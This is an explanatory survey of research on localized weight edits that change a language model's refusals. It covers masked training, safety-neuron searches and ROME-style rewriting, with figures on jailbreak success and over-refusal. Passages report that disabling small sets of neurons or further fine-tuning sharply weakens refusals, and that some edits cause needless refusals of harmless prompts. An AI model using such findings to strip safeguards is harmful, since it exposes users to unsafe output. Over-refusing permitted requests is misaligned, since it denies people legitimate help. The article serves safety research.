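# Localized weight edits for AI alignment: changing refusals and values without full fine-tuning

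## What a localized weight edit is and why people want one

A language model computes its answers from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A localized weight edit changes the model's behavior by altering only a small, chosen part of them. The usual alternative is full fine-tuning, further training in which every weight may change. Researchers first developed localized edits to correct facts, such as the name of a head of government, and later applied them to refusals, moral judgments and other dispositions.

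*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, on 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests as role play or indirect questions. The model gave unsafe answers to 25.7 percent of them, and a version that another developer had trained further on Chinese-language reasoning and science gave unsafe answers to 58.0 percent. Whoever runs that version can make it refuse more often by retraining the whole model or by changing a small part. On the original Phi-4-mini, retraining everything cut the unsafe share to 0.3 percent, and training only 0.2 million numbers attached to selected units inside the network cut it to 0.7 percent. Applying the same method to the same units in the further-trained version cut its unsafe share to 1.4 percent.

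### Weights, activations and neurons

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. As these lists move through the network they are its hidden activations. Activations differ with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. Each list h passes through a stack of transformer layers, and each layer adds two corrections to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer computes:

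h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + FFN(h′)

The attention block (Attn) brings in information from other tokens. The feed-forward block (FFN) works on each token separately, and in most current models it has three weight matrices, known as gate (G), up (U) and down (D):

FFN(x) = [σ(xG) ⊙ (xU)] D

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of the list in square brackets is one hidden unit, usually called a "neuron". *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "neuron" for any single output of any of the three matrices, together with the weights that compute it, so neuron counts from different papers are hard to compare.

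Fine-tuning continues training on new examples. A loss measures how improbable the desired answer is under the current weights, and its gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Training moves every weight a small step against its gradient. For refusal training, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals could lower its loss by refusing everything. Behrouzi and colleagues used 20,000 examples, half of each kind.

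LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the common cheap variant. It freezes each original matrix W and trains only an addition to it, the product of two thin matrices A and B times a fixed scale γ:

W′ = W + γAB

With thin matrices A and B of width 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of the 16.8 million in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so training needs fewer resources. But the product AB generally changes all 16.8 million entries, so LoRA doesn't confine the change to chosen weights within the matrix.

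### The editing problem

An edit starts from an input and a new output that the original model f does not give. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, write the requirement on the edited model f* in two lines:

f*(x) = the new output, if x is in scope

f*(x) = f(x), if x is out of scope

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines an edit's scope as all inputs whose correct answer the edit affects. If an edit changes a model's answer so that it names Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, rephrased versions of the question are in scope. The true-or-false question of whether Theresa May holds the office is also in scope, even though its new answer, "false", doesn't appear in the edit. The paper calls this a hard in-scope example. A hard out-of-scope example resembles the edit but should keep its old answer, such as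 a question about one warship's class after an edit to another's.

The scope of a refusal edit is harder to define. A request for bomb instructions inside a short story is in scope, while a question about how to kill a frozen computer process is out of scope. Many different refusals would be acceptable, so there is also no single target string. *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines behavior editing as a constrained optimization problem, minimizing the loss on the target behavior in the chosen scenarios subject to f*(x) = f(x) for every other input. Experimenters can't check every other input, so they test a sample. Because the right scope may be ambiguous, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, whoever picks the sample largely decides what counts as a good edit.

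Many different models can fit the same edit examples perfectly and still disagree on other inputs, as Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. The model a developer ends up with depends on the starting weights, the layers the method changes and details of the optimizer. They tested MEMIT, a successor to ROME (a method that rewrites a single matrix directly), by editing one fact about a subject and then asking about a different fact. In 70 to 75 percent of cases, across three models, the edited model favored the newly inserted answer, as if a person's new birthplace were also their employer.

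### Masks

Ordinary training becomes localized training with one extra multiplication. A mask M is an array of ones and zeros in the shape of the weights, with a one wherever a weight may change. In Kang, Avestimehr and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, the update with step size η is:

W ← W − η (gradient ⊙ M)

Suppose a model has three weights, 0.50, −1.20 and 0.30, with gradients 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1 and a step size of 0.1. One step of ordinary training moves them to 0.48, −1.24 and 0.31. With the same data and loss, the mask (1, 0, 0) limits the update to the first weight, so they become 0.48, −1.20 and 0.30.

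*From Parameters to Data* (2026) applies this rule to whole attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block, and treats it as equivalent to freezing all unselected weights. But many optimizers also shrink every weight slightly at each step, so the unselected weights still drift unless the mask covers that shrinkage too.

Masks can also be combined with LoRA. Yu and colleagues multiply the low-rank update by a mask so that it changes only the weights of selected neurons. Neuron-selective training like this and ROME's direct rewriting of weights are both locate-then-edit methods, which find the weights behind a behavior and then change them.

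### Testing an edit

Edit success is the share of edited cases in which the model gives the intended new output. It is the easiest thing to achieve, but it is weak evidence of how useful the edit is, which depends on generalization, locality and persistence.

Generalization means that the edit also works on new inputs that call for the same change. For facts, Yao and colleagues measure it as accuracy on rephrased questions. Behrouzi and colleagues use a harder test for refusals by training on plainly worded harmful requests and testing on disguised ones.

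Locality means that an edit leaves behavior outside its intended scope unchanged. The standard measure, which *HoReN* (2026) still uses, compares the edited model's output with the original's token by token. It ignores whether either output is correct, so repeating the original model's mistakes doesn't lower the score.

An edit is persistent if it still works after the model is trained further on something else. The standard editing metrics don't measure persistence, but it matters a good deal for safety because later fine-tuning often erodes refusals, as it did in the Chinese version of Phi-4-mini.

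An edit that changes a small part of a model's weights can still change much of its behavior. Yao and colleagues inserted counterfactual statements into GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by fine-tuning only the part that ROME also edits. Edit success was 99.9 percent and generalization 97.5 percent, but locality was 1.0 percent, meaning that almost every unrelated answer changed. ROME scored 99.8, 86.6 and 93.6 percent on the same measures. The outcome can therefore depend on how a method changes the weights as well as which weights it changes.

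Experiments on refusals mostly use two other metrics. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts that draw an unsafe answer, so lower is safer. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Neither rate means much alone. For example, a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

Attack success rate (ASR) and over-refusal rate both depend heavily on the test. A second model usually judges which answers are unsafe, and when Behrouzi and colleagues switched judges, the average ASR of their ten unmodified models fell from 44.5 to 17.0 percent. They measured their over-refusal rate of 0.9 percent on questions from Natural Reasoning, the dataset that also supplied their harmless training examples. XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, is a harder test.

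### Prompts and run-time steering

A developer can also change behavior without touching the weights. The simplest way is to put an instruction in the prompt. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) train a prefix of 50 artificial tokens that is placed before every input and, for Llama-2-7B, amounts to 0.003 percent of the model's parameters. Activation steering alters the hidden activations while the model runs. It needs extra code on every call, and Behrouzi and colleagues object to the added computation and more complicated deployment. A finished weight edit changes only the numbers in the model file, so the architecture and the computation needed to run the model stay the same.

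Methods that leave the weights alone have advantages. A developer can withdraw a prefix by deleting it. In Yao and colleagues' tests, methods that froze the original weights stayed fairly stable through long series of edits, while ROME did well for ten edits and had degraded by a hundred. But prompts can also change the model's answers on unrelated inputs. Putting the new fact in the prompt gave GPT-J an edit success of 99.6 percent on the counterfactual statements and a locality of only 35.6 percent.

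### The case for localized edits

Proponents' first argument for localized edits is that they take fewer resources. Huang and colleagues say that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, is too expensive and needs too much data for fine-grained control or quick adaptation. They credit model editing with "surgical precision". Behrouzi and colleagues report that full fine-tuning trains an average of 7.6 billion parameters, while their method trains 0.4 million. That ratio overstates the saving in computation, since each training step still runs the whole network forward and sends gradients back through much of it. The savings in memory and storage are clearer.

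Speed matters because customers may keep using a model with a known safety gap until the next release. Arif and colleagues describe a vendor that releases major versions only once or twice a year. They propose the prefix as a solution, but the scenario is an equally good argument for a quick weight edit.

A small edit is also easier to inspect. The developer can list the changed weights, store the change separately and reuse the list on related models, as Behrouzi and colleagues did with ten models fine-tuned from their test models. But the list doesn't explain how those weights affect the model's behavior. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) states a similar limit: it identifies which neurons affect safety, but not how they do so.

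The last claim is that a localized edit disturbs the rest of the model less. Safety training often makes a model less capable, a loss known as the alignment tax, and Yu and colleagues suspect that unconstrained updates also change weights that serve other purposes. They compared unmasked LoRA with two masks of equal size, one over neurons their search had linked to refusal and one over random neurons. HarmBench is a set of harmful requests, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

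| Model | Refusal training | ASR, HarmBench (%) | Over-refusal, XSTest (%) | Accuracy, GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 50.3 | 0.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | LoRA, no mask | 17.0 | 18.8 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | random mask | 18.9 | 2.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | refusal mask | 5.7 | 1.6 | 48.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | none | 34.0 | 5.2 | 83.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | LoRA, no mask | 0.6 | 28.4 | 80.5 |
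| Qwen-2.5-7B | random mask | 20.8 | 5.6 | 84.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | refusal mask | 6.9 | 6.8 | 83.2 |

The random mask preserved mathematics and limited over-refusal about as well as the targeted one, so most of these benefits seem to come from changing few weights, regardless of which ones. The targeted mask did lower the ASR more than the random mask, on average across four training runs. Unmasked LoRA made Qwen safer than the targeted edit did, but also caused many needless refusals. On XSTest's harmful prompts, the targeted edit lowered Llama's ASR only from 64.5 to 62.0 percent, while LoRA lowered it to 50.5 percent. Some of the low over-refusal on Llama may therefore just reflect how little the edit changed the model's responses to borderline requests.

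### The assumption underneath

Localized editing assumes that the behavior sits in a small part of the network and that this part does little else. The evidence that the part is small is fairly good. In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that safety neurons make up less than 1 percent of the parameters. Yu and colleagues switched off a similarly small set in Llama-3-8B before any safety training, and the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 48.4 to 91.2 percent. Switching off the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

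Separability is more doubtful. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* reports that safety neurons and helpfulness neurons overlap heavily. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) subtracted a model's weights before alignment from its weights after it and extracted the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. Both kinds of training were more effective with these directions than with random ones. Removing the directions from a mixed update lowered both usefulness and harm. These directions run across whole matrices, so the experiment doesn't rule out a separable list of neurons, but it makes a clean split between safety and everything else look less likely.

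There may not be a single set of refusal neurons to find. When Yu and colleagues repeated their search independently on the same model, each run returned a set of neurons that could produce refusals on its own, but the sets shared only 26 percent of their neurons on average.

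## How the weights behind a behavior are found, and whether searches agree

Every search for the weights behind a behavior needs a set of prompts, a score for each part of the network and a cutoff. Some scores estimate the effect of changing a part, while others only measure how active it is. Two searches of the same model can therefore return different weights even when both are done correctly.

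### Causal tracing and its cheaper approximation

Causal tracing looks for the hidden activations that a particular answer depends on. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The input is a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the expected next word is "Seattle". The model processes the sentence three times:

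1. In the clean run it reads the sentence normally, and the experimenter stores every hidden activation.
2. In the corrupted run the experimenter adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run the noise stays, but the experimenter sets the activation at one token and one layer back to its clean value. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

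The score is the part of the lost probability that comes back:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

The output is a grid with one score for each token and layer. Averaged over 1,000 factual statements, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only one block's contribution at that token, feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention blocks only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer.

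The grid locates the activations that matter, and the weights must be inferred from them. The middle feed-forward matrices compute those activations, so they probably store the fact. A high score doesn't guarantee that editing the weights at that location will work.

Tracing suits refusals less well than facts. It tracks the probability of one expected word, while a refusal can begin in many ways and run for several sentences. It's also slow, because each run restores the model's state at only one layer and one token. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token sentence takes 480 runs, and scoring single neurons would take far more.

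Gradients can estimate all of these scores at once. The estimate for a unit is the difference between its clean and corrupted activations, multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. This estimate can be wrong because it uses the gradient at only one point. Suppose a refusal score rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the corrupted activation is 0 and the clean one is 2, restoring the clean activation raises the score by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is also zero.

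Integrated gradients fix this by averaging the gradient along the straight path between the two values. Here the gradient is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the difference of 2 gives the correct answer of 1. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) uses this idea to score the connections between components, such as the link from an attention head to a later feed-forward block. Its inputs are a clean prompt, a corrupted version of it and a number to track, for example how much likelier a refusal is than compliance. The path runs between the two prompts' starting activations:

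score of u→v = (clean output of u − corrupted output of u) · average gradient at the input of v

The output is a ranked list of connections, and the highest-ranked ones form a "circuit". The weights to edit are then the matrices inside the circuit's components. The approximation can lose information. For factual recall, Meng and colleagues found integrated gradients less informative than causal tracing.

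### Comparing an aligned model with an unaligned one

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched for what safety training changed in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (later retitled *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*). They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B first to follow instructions, then to prefer the less harmful of two answers. The safety training only rescaled activations in the feed-forward blocks, so each neuron kept its incoming and outgoing weights, and its activations before and after safety training can be compared.

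The unaligned model first answers each prompt. Both models then read the same prompt and the same answer, and each feed-forward neuron gets a change score:

change score = √[average over answer tokens of (aligned activation − unaligned activation)²]

For example, a neuron whose two activations differ by 0, 0.4 and 0.3 on three tokens scores 0.29. The method then ranks all feed-forward neurons by score.

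This score responds to anything the training changed, which could include tone or length, so Chen and colleagues tested the ranking directly. While the unaligned model wrote an answer, they replaced the activations of the top-ranked neurons, token by token, with the aligned model's activations on the same text. Doing this for about 20,000 neurons, or 2.9 to 5.7 percent depending on the model, recovered over 90 percent of the aligned model's safety, as scored by a separate grading model. Replacing the activations of random neurons with the same spread over the layers had no effect.

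The researchers checked which words each safety neuron's output weights promote and found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, which have no obvious connection to safety. About 15,000 of these neurons turned up again when the researchers trained for helpfulness and repeated the search. Copying only the shared neurons' activations from the helpfulness-trained Llama-2 into the safety-trained one made its answers more helpful and less safe, and the reverse swap had the opposite effect. So the same neurons can contribute to both helpfulness and safety, with different activation patterns.

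### Scoring neurons by their effect on a layer

The method of Zhao and colleagues needs one aligned model and a list of harmful queries. A neuron here is one row or column of any weight matrix, including the attention matrices. Its importance for a query is the distance between a layer's output h with the neuron and without it:

importance for query x = ‖h(x) without the neuron − h(x)‖

A neuron counts as a safety neuron only if its importance reaches a threshold for every query on the list.

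Removing neurons one at a time would take too long, so the paper derives shortcuts. For a feed-forward neuron, the distance is the size of its activation times the length of its row in the down matrix. For an attention neuron, the shortcut measures the change in the attention pattern, which is the share of attention each token gets. The two shortcuts measure different quantities on different scales, which matters for any claim that one kind of neuron outnumbers the other.

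The search uses no harmless queries for comparison. A neuron that helps process any English sentence could therefore pass the test, and the paper offers a variant that leaves out neurons with a general role. The result also depends on the number of queries, because a neuron must pass on every query, so adding one can only remove neurons. The language of the queries matters a lot too. With harmful queries in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, the sets for two languages typically shared less than 30 percent of their neurons.

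### Linear probes

Behrouzi and colleagues do compare harmful with harmless prompts. Their input is an equal number of each, and their neurons are the outputs of the gate and up matrices. For each prompt they keep only a neuron's highest activation over all tokens, because the harmful intent may show in just a few words and an average would dilute it. They then train a linear probe for each layer, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations h whether the prompt is harmful:

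P(harmful) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Each neuron's probe weight w becomes a standardized score:

z = (w − mean of the layer's probe weights) / their standard deviation

The search selects neurons with a positive probe weight and a z-score above a threshold, which is 3 in the main experiments. If a layer's probe weights have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a neuron with a weight of 0.07 passes (z = 3.5), but one with a weight of 0.05 does not (z = 2.5).

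Standardizing probe weights within each layer keeps layers with large weights from dominating the selection, but it also discards most of the information about which layers matter. Neurons that stand out within their layer are selected even if the layer separates harmful from harmless prompts poorly.

A probe finds neurons that help recognize harmful prompts, but these neurons may not cause refusals. The harmless prompts all came from Natural Reasoning, a set of reasoning questions, so some selected neurons may respond to the style or topic of a prompt more than to its harmfulness.

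### Expected Safety Impact

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, score single weights by how much a typical change in each would affect the safety of the model's answers. The model answers harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection, and a judge model estimates the probability that each answer is safe. The average of these probabilities is S. The score for a weight θ is:

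ESI(θ) = |σ(θ) × gradient of S with respect to θ|

The factor σ is a standard deviation that represents how much θ is expected to change. The output is the top-ranked weights, usually 1 percent of the total.

A model picks one token at a time, and a discrete choice has no gradient. To get one, Qi and colleagues replace each chosen token with a weighted blend of all tokens, concentrated on the most likely ones, which makes the judge's score a smooth function of the model's weights. A matrix matches the model's vocabulary to the judge's.

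A weight in a finished model has only one value, so σ presumably describes the spread of a larger group, such as the matrix it belongs to. If so, σ doesn't affect the ranking within a matrix at all. It only shifts the balance between matrices, and this is exactly what decides where safety seems to be. Three invented weights show how much the choice of multiplier matters:

| Weight | Value | Gradient | Spread of its matrix | Gradient alone | Value × gradient | Spread × gradient |
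|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.2 | **0.012** | 0.004 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.01 | **0.4** | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.006 | **0.015** |

Each score ranks a different weight highest. SNIP, a score from research on pruning (shrinking models by deleting weights), multiplies a weight's value by its gradient. It also uses an ordinary training loss where ESI uses the judge.

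In studies that test their own lists, disabling or disturbing the located units weakens refusals, while doing the same to random units has little effect. ESI beat Zhao and colleagues' ranking, SNIP, and Wanda (another pruning score) on this test for every model in the paper's main comparison. But the test suits ESI particularly well, because ESI estimates almost the same thing, the effect of a small disturbance on a safety judge.

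Some searches select units jointly rather than scoring each one separately. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) attach an on/off switch to every unit and train all the switches together, with a penalty that keeps the selected set small. They searched one Llama model for attention heads alone, neurons alone, and both together. Searching neurons alone worked about as well as searching both, so a list that includes attention heads is weak evidence that refusals need those particular heads.

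### Where the searches place safety

| Study | Unit | Parts searched | Where safety appears to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | hidden unit | feed-forward only | no comparison with attention |
| Behrouzi and colleagues | output of the gate or up matrix | feed-forward only | no comparison with attention |
| Zhao and colleagues | row or column of a matrix | attention and feed-forward | mostly attention, in the first several layers |
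| Qi and colleagues | single weight | attention and feed-forward | value matrices and feed-forward blocks in middle layers; late feed-forward blocks in mixture-of-experts models |
| Weight transplants (2026) | whole matrices | attention and feed-forward | feed-forward blocks, especially layers 8 to 11 |

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) ran the transplants shown in the last row. They copied selected matrices from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then counted refusals on prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused. With RealSafe-R1-7B as the source, copying all feed-forward matrices produced 61 refusals on 100 harmful prompts, and copying all attention matrices produced 8. On 100 harmless prompts, the feed-forward transplant produced 33 refusals and the attention transplant produced 2. The comparison is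 somewhat uneven because the feed-forward matrices in this model hold about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices.

Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six of Zong and colleagues' searches (two pairs of models, three sets of prompts), but a tie-breaking rule decided two of them, which weakens the evidence for this block. Each search added four-layer blocks of feed-forward weights one at a time, always taking the block that gained the most refusals. In one of the two tied searches, no single block produced any refusals, and in the other, layers 8 to 11 tied with four other blocks. On the 100 harmful prompts, layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals on their own, and the runner-up, layers 20 to 23, produced 11. The blocks also interact, since adding the seventh block to the first six lowered the count from 64 refusals to 61. The more important half of the network also differed between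 the two model pairs. For RealSafe, the second half transferred more refusals on the 100 prompts, while for the other pair, nearly all of the effect came from the first half on two of the three prompt sets.

Some of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from differences in which weights they searched and how they label layers. Studies that searched only the feed-forward blocks provide no evidence against a role for attention. The "first several layers" of Zhao and colleagues extend to layer 10 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, so they include much of what others call the middle.

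The best-known figure on attention's share is that 77 percent of the safety neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat are attention neurons. It depends partly on how many neurons the search code keeps from each matrix. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) takes its cutoffs from the published code, which for each query keeps the top 1,000 neurons in each of three attention matrices and the top 2,000 in each of two feed-forward matrices. With these quotas, 43 percent of the candidates in every layer are attention neurons before the code drops those not kept for every query. If the 77 percent comes from the same settings, attention neurons must have passed that test more often than feed-forward neurons.

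Different definitions explain more of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues look for neurons that matter when a model processes a harmful request. They suggest that attention neurons dominate because spotting a threat mainly requires understanding the text. A transplant can only reveal what safety training changed. Suppose an early attention neuron helps the model understand that a request is about explosives, and works the same way in both models. Removing it could damage refusals, but copying it would transfer nothing. Both results could then be right, and someone who wants to install refusals would learn more from the transplant.

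Some disagreement remains between Qi and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, although both start from harmful prompts and an aligned model, include attention, and studied Llama-3-8B. One study points to value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on. The other's published shortcut for attention depends on the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens attention draws on. The finding about late feed-forward blocks in mixture-of-experts models also calls for some caution. These models contain many alternative feed-forward blocks ("experts") and use only a few for each token. Qi and colleagues add up the scores of all weights in a layer, so the experts' share of the total may partly reflect how many weights they hold, although that wouldn't explain why the late layers stand out.

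### Repeating a search with other prompts

In February 2026, Li and colleagues ran a more basic check on four published methods. They tested whether each method finds the same weights in the same model when the harmful prompts change. They argue that different prompts should lead to the same weights if a "safety region" is a real property of the model.

For each method they used the original prompts and nine more sets of the same size, drawn from a large public collection of harmful questions and answers. The sets held 128 to 2,000 examples, depending on the method, for all but the layer search. They measured agreement as intersection over union:

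overlap = units found with all ten sets / units found with at least one set

They then ran each search on harmless instructions, removed the resulting "utility" units from all ten lists and measured the overlap again.

| Method | Unit | Overlap of ten lists | After removing utility units |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weight | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weight | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
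| Zhao and colleagues | row or column | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weight | 0.39 and 0.45; 0.01 on Mistral | 0.08 and 0.09; 0.001 on Mistral |
| SafeLayer | whole layer | not reproduced | not reproduced |

Each method's range covers three or four models. The range for SNIP and Wanda, which the paper counts as one method, also covers several cutoffs. NLSR trains a LoRA addition for extra safety and keeps its largest entries. Its near-zero result on Mistral may be partly an artifact, because two LoRA additions can have different entries in their matrices A and B but the same product, and therefore the same effect.

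SafeLayer works in two stages. The first compares a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, layer by layer, to find where they start to differ, and it gave consistent layers across the ten sets. The second scales those layers up or down and uses the change in needless refusals to set the exact boundaries. Li and colleagues, who built their own GPT-4-based judge for that evaluation, could not reproduce it and found no unique set of layers across three datasets. The rough location therefore held up, but the exact boundaries failed to replicate.

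An overlap of 0.28 is still far above chance. Two random selections of 1 percent of the weights would overlap by about 0.005, and ten would share almost no weights. The searches therefore find something about the model, but exactly which weights they select depends heavily on the prompts.

The drop after removing utility units is more damaging, because it implies that most of the neurons this search finds reliably also matter for harmless requests. With Zhao and colleagues' method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16. For every 100 neurons on at least one list, 62 were on all ten. To bring the overlap down to 0.16, at least 55 of those 62 must have been utility neurons, which leaves 7 shared neurons out of 45. The same calculation for the other three models gives similar proportions of utility neurons among the shared ones, all above 80 percent.

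These neurons may still matter for refusals. Li and colleagues point out that a model has to understand a request before it can recognize it as harmful, so removing every utility neuron may also remove some that refusals need. But the result does weaken the case for a stable set of neurons that serve safety alone. Anyone who plans to freeze "the safety neurons" during later training would get a different list from different prompts.

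The choice of prompts can also make a search look more stable than it is. Li and colleagues applied Zhao and colleagues' method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, starting with the original prompts and adding the nine new sets one by one. The last addition lowered the overlap by only 3.3 percent, so the lists appeared to be converging. When they reversed the order and added the original set last, the overlap fell by 23.7 percent. The nine new sets all came from one collection and were nearly identical in meaning, so their agreement mostly reflected their common source.

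When each prompt set covered a single kind of harm, such as cybercrime or drugs, SNIP and Wanda produced more similar lists for sets with more similar meaning, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For Zhao and colleagues' method, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28, so the topic of the prompts explains little of its instability.

### Why two lists can agree when ten do not

Behrouzi and colleagues report much better agreement. They ran their probe search with two collections of harmful prompts, and the resulting lists overlapped by 90.2 percent on average across ten models, with a range of 83.9 to 94.9 percent. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, the same measure Li and colleagues use under another name.

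Much of the gap could arise because one study compared two lists and the other compared ten. Suppose a model has 100 neurons that a search could select, and each of ten searches finds 95 of them and misses a different five. Any two lists then share 90 of the 100 neurons, but all ten share only 50, even though the searches are equally reliable in both comparisons. If the searches mostly missed the same few borderline neurons, the ten-way overlap would be much higher, so converting one figure into the other requires knowing how much the misses overlap.

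The experiments differ in other ways that favor the probe. Behrouzi and colleagues changed the harmful prompts but kept the harmless ones, so half of the probe's data was the same both times, and they kept the rest of its setup fixed. In a separate test they changed only the random seed for training the probe, and the selected neurons overlapped by 76.8 percent on average, with a low of 63.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the seed therefore changed more of the selected neurons than changing the harmful prompts did. They attribute the seed's effect mostly to neurons near the threshold and to redundant ones. That is plausible, since a linear probe can divide its weight between two similar neurons in many ways without predicting any worse. Changing the seed, the harmful prompts and the harmless prompts together would probably lower the overlap further.

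On the other hand, the probe already contrasts harmful with harmless prompts, and Zhao and colleagues' search does not. The fairer comparison may be with the overlaps of 0.14 to 0.19 that remain after removing utility neurons. Counting ten lists instead of two may not explain a gap that large, so the probe could be more stable. Neither study tested this by applying the probe to ten varied datasets.

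Chen and colleagues report an even higher overlap, above 95 percent, but they varied the random seed. They repeated the instruction and safety training with five seeds and compared the neurons that had changed most. This shows that the same training data alters much the same neurons each time, but not whether different safety data would alter them too.

Someone editing a model may not need identical lists. In *SafeEvo*, sets with little in common could each produce refusals. If networks are that redundant, editing either of two quite different lists might work equally well. One could test this by making the same edit with lists from different prompt sets and comparing the edited models' refusals. Li and colleagues measured only how much the lists overlap, and left the relationship between overlap and actual safety for future work.

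## Rewriting one matrix directly: ROME and its successors

Given a layer and a token, ROME uses a formula to calculate a new version of one feed-forward matrix, without needing a list of neurons. MEMIT and AlphaEdit extend that formula to thousands of edits. Researchers built all three to edit facts, where the new answer is a known word or phrase. EVA, a method from May 2026, adapts the formula to refusals.

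### A matrix that maps keys to values

In a feed-forward block, the down matrix turns the activations of the hidden units into the block's output. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a memory. The list of activations going in is a key k, the list coming out is a value v, and the matrix W connects them:

v = Wk

ROME's keys and values are different from the keys and values in attention. When GPT-2 XL reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", the key at the last token of "Space Needle" identifies the landmark, and the value contains what the model has learned about it, such as its city. To make the model place the landmark in Paris, ROME keeps the key and changes the value.

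Changing one key-value pair usually disturbs others, because changing what one key retrieves also changes what any overlapping key retrieves. ROME can't avoid this, but its formula controls which keys' retrieved values change most.

### Deriving ROME's update

Let the columns of K be the keys already in use and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training left W as the best least-squares fit between them, which means:

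W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

The edited matrix W′ has to map the new key k* exactly to the new value v*. Among all the matrices that do so, ROME wants the one with the smallest total squared error on the old pairs. This is a standard constrained problem. Adding a multiplier Λ for the constraint and setting the derivative to zero gives:

W′ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ

Write C for K Kᵀ and subtract the first equation from the second:

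(W′ − W) C = Λ k*ᵀ

W′ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The requirement W′k* = v* then fixes Λ, and the full update is:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The first factor, v* − Wk*, is the gap between the value the model should retrieve and the one it retrieves now. The rest of the expression determines what fraction of that gap is added to the output for each key. For k*, the fraction is 1. The output for any other key shifts along the same line, by an amount that depends on the key's overlap with C⁻¹k*.

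C records how often and how strongly the model uses each key direction. Nobody has the full set of old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text and reuse it for every edit to that layer.

A case with two dimensions shows what C does. Let W be the identity matrix, C = diag(4, 1), k* = (1, 1) and v* = (0, 2). The first key direction is then the common one. The calculation runs:

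v* − Wk* = (0, 2) − (1, 1) = (−1, 1)

C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1)

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 1.25

W′ = [[0.8, −0.8], [0.2, 1.8]]

Multiplying W′ by (1, 1) gives (0, 2), so the edit meets its target. The output for the common key (1, 0) moves by 0.28, and the output for the rare key (0, 1) moves by 1.13. If C were the identity, both would move by 0.71, so ROME's use of C reduces the change for the common key and increases it for the rare one. This is useful if the sample used to estimate C resembles the text the model will process, but the sample comes from an encyclopedia, which contains few chat requests and few refusals.

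### Where the key and the value come from

To get k*, ROME has the model generate 50 random sequences of 2 to 10 tokens and puts each one in front of the subject's name. It then averages the keys at the last token of the name, so that k* depends less on the preceding text.

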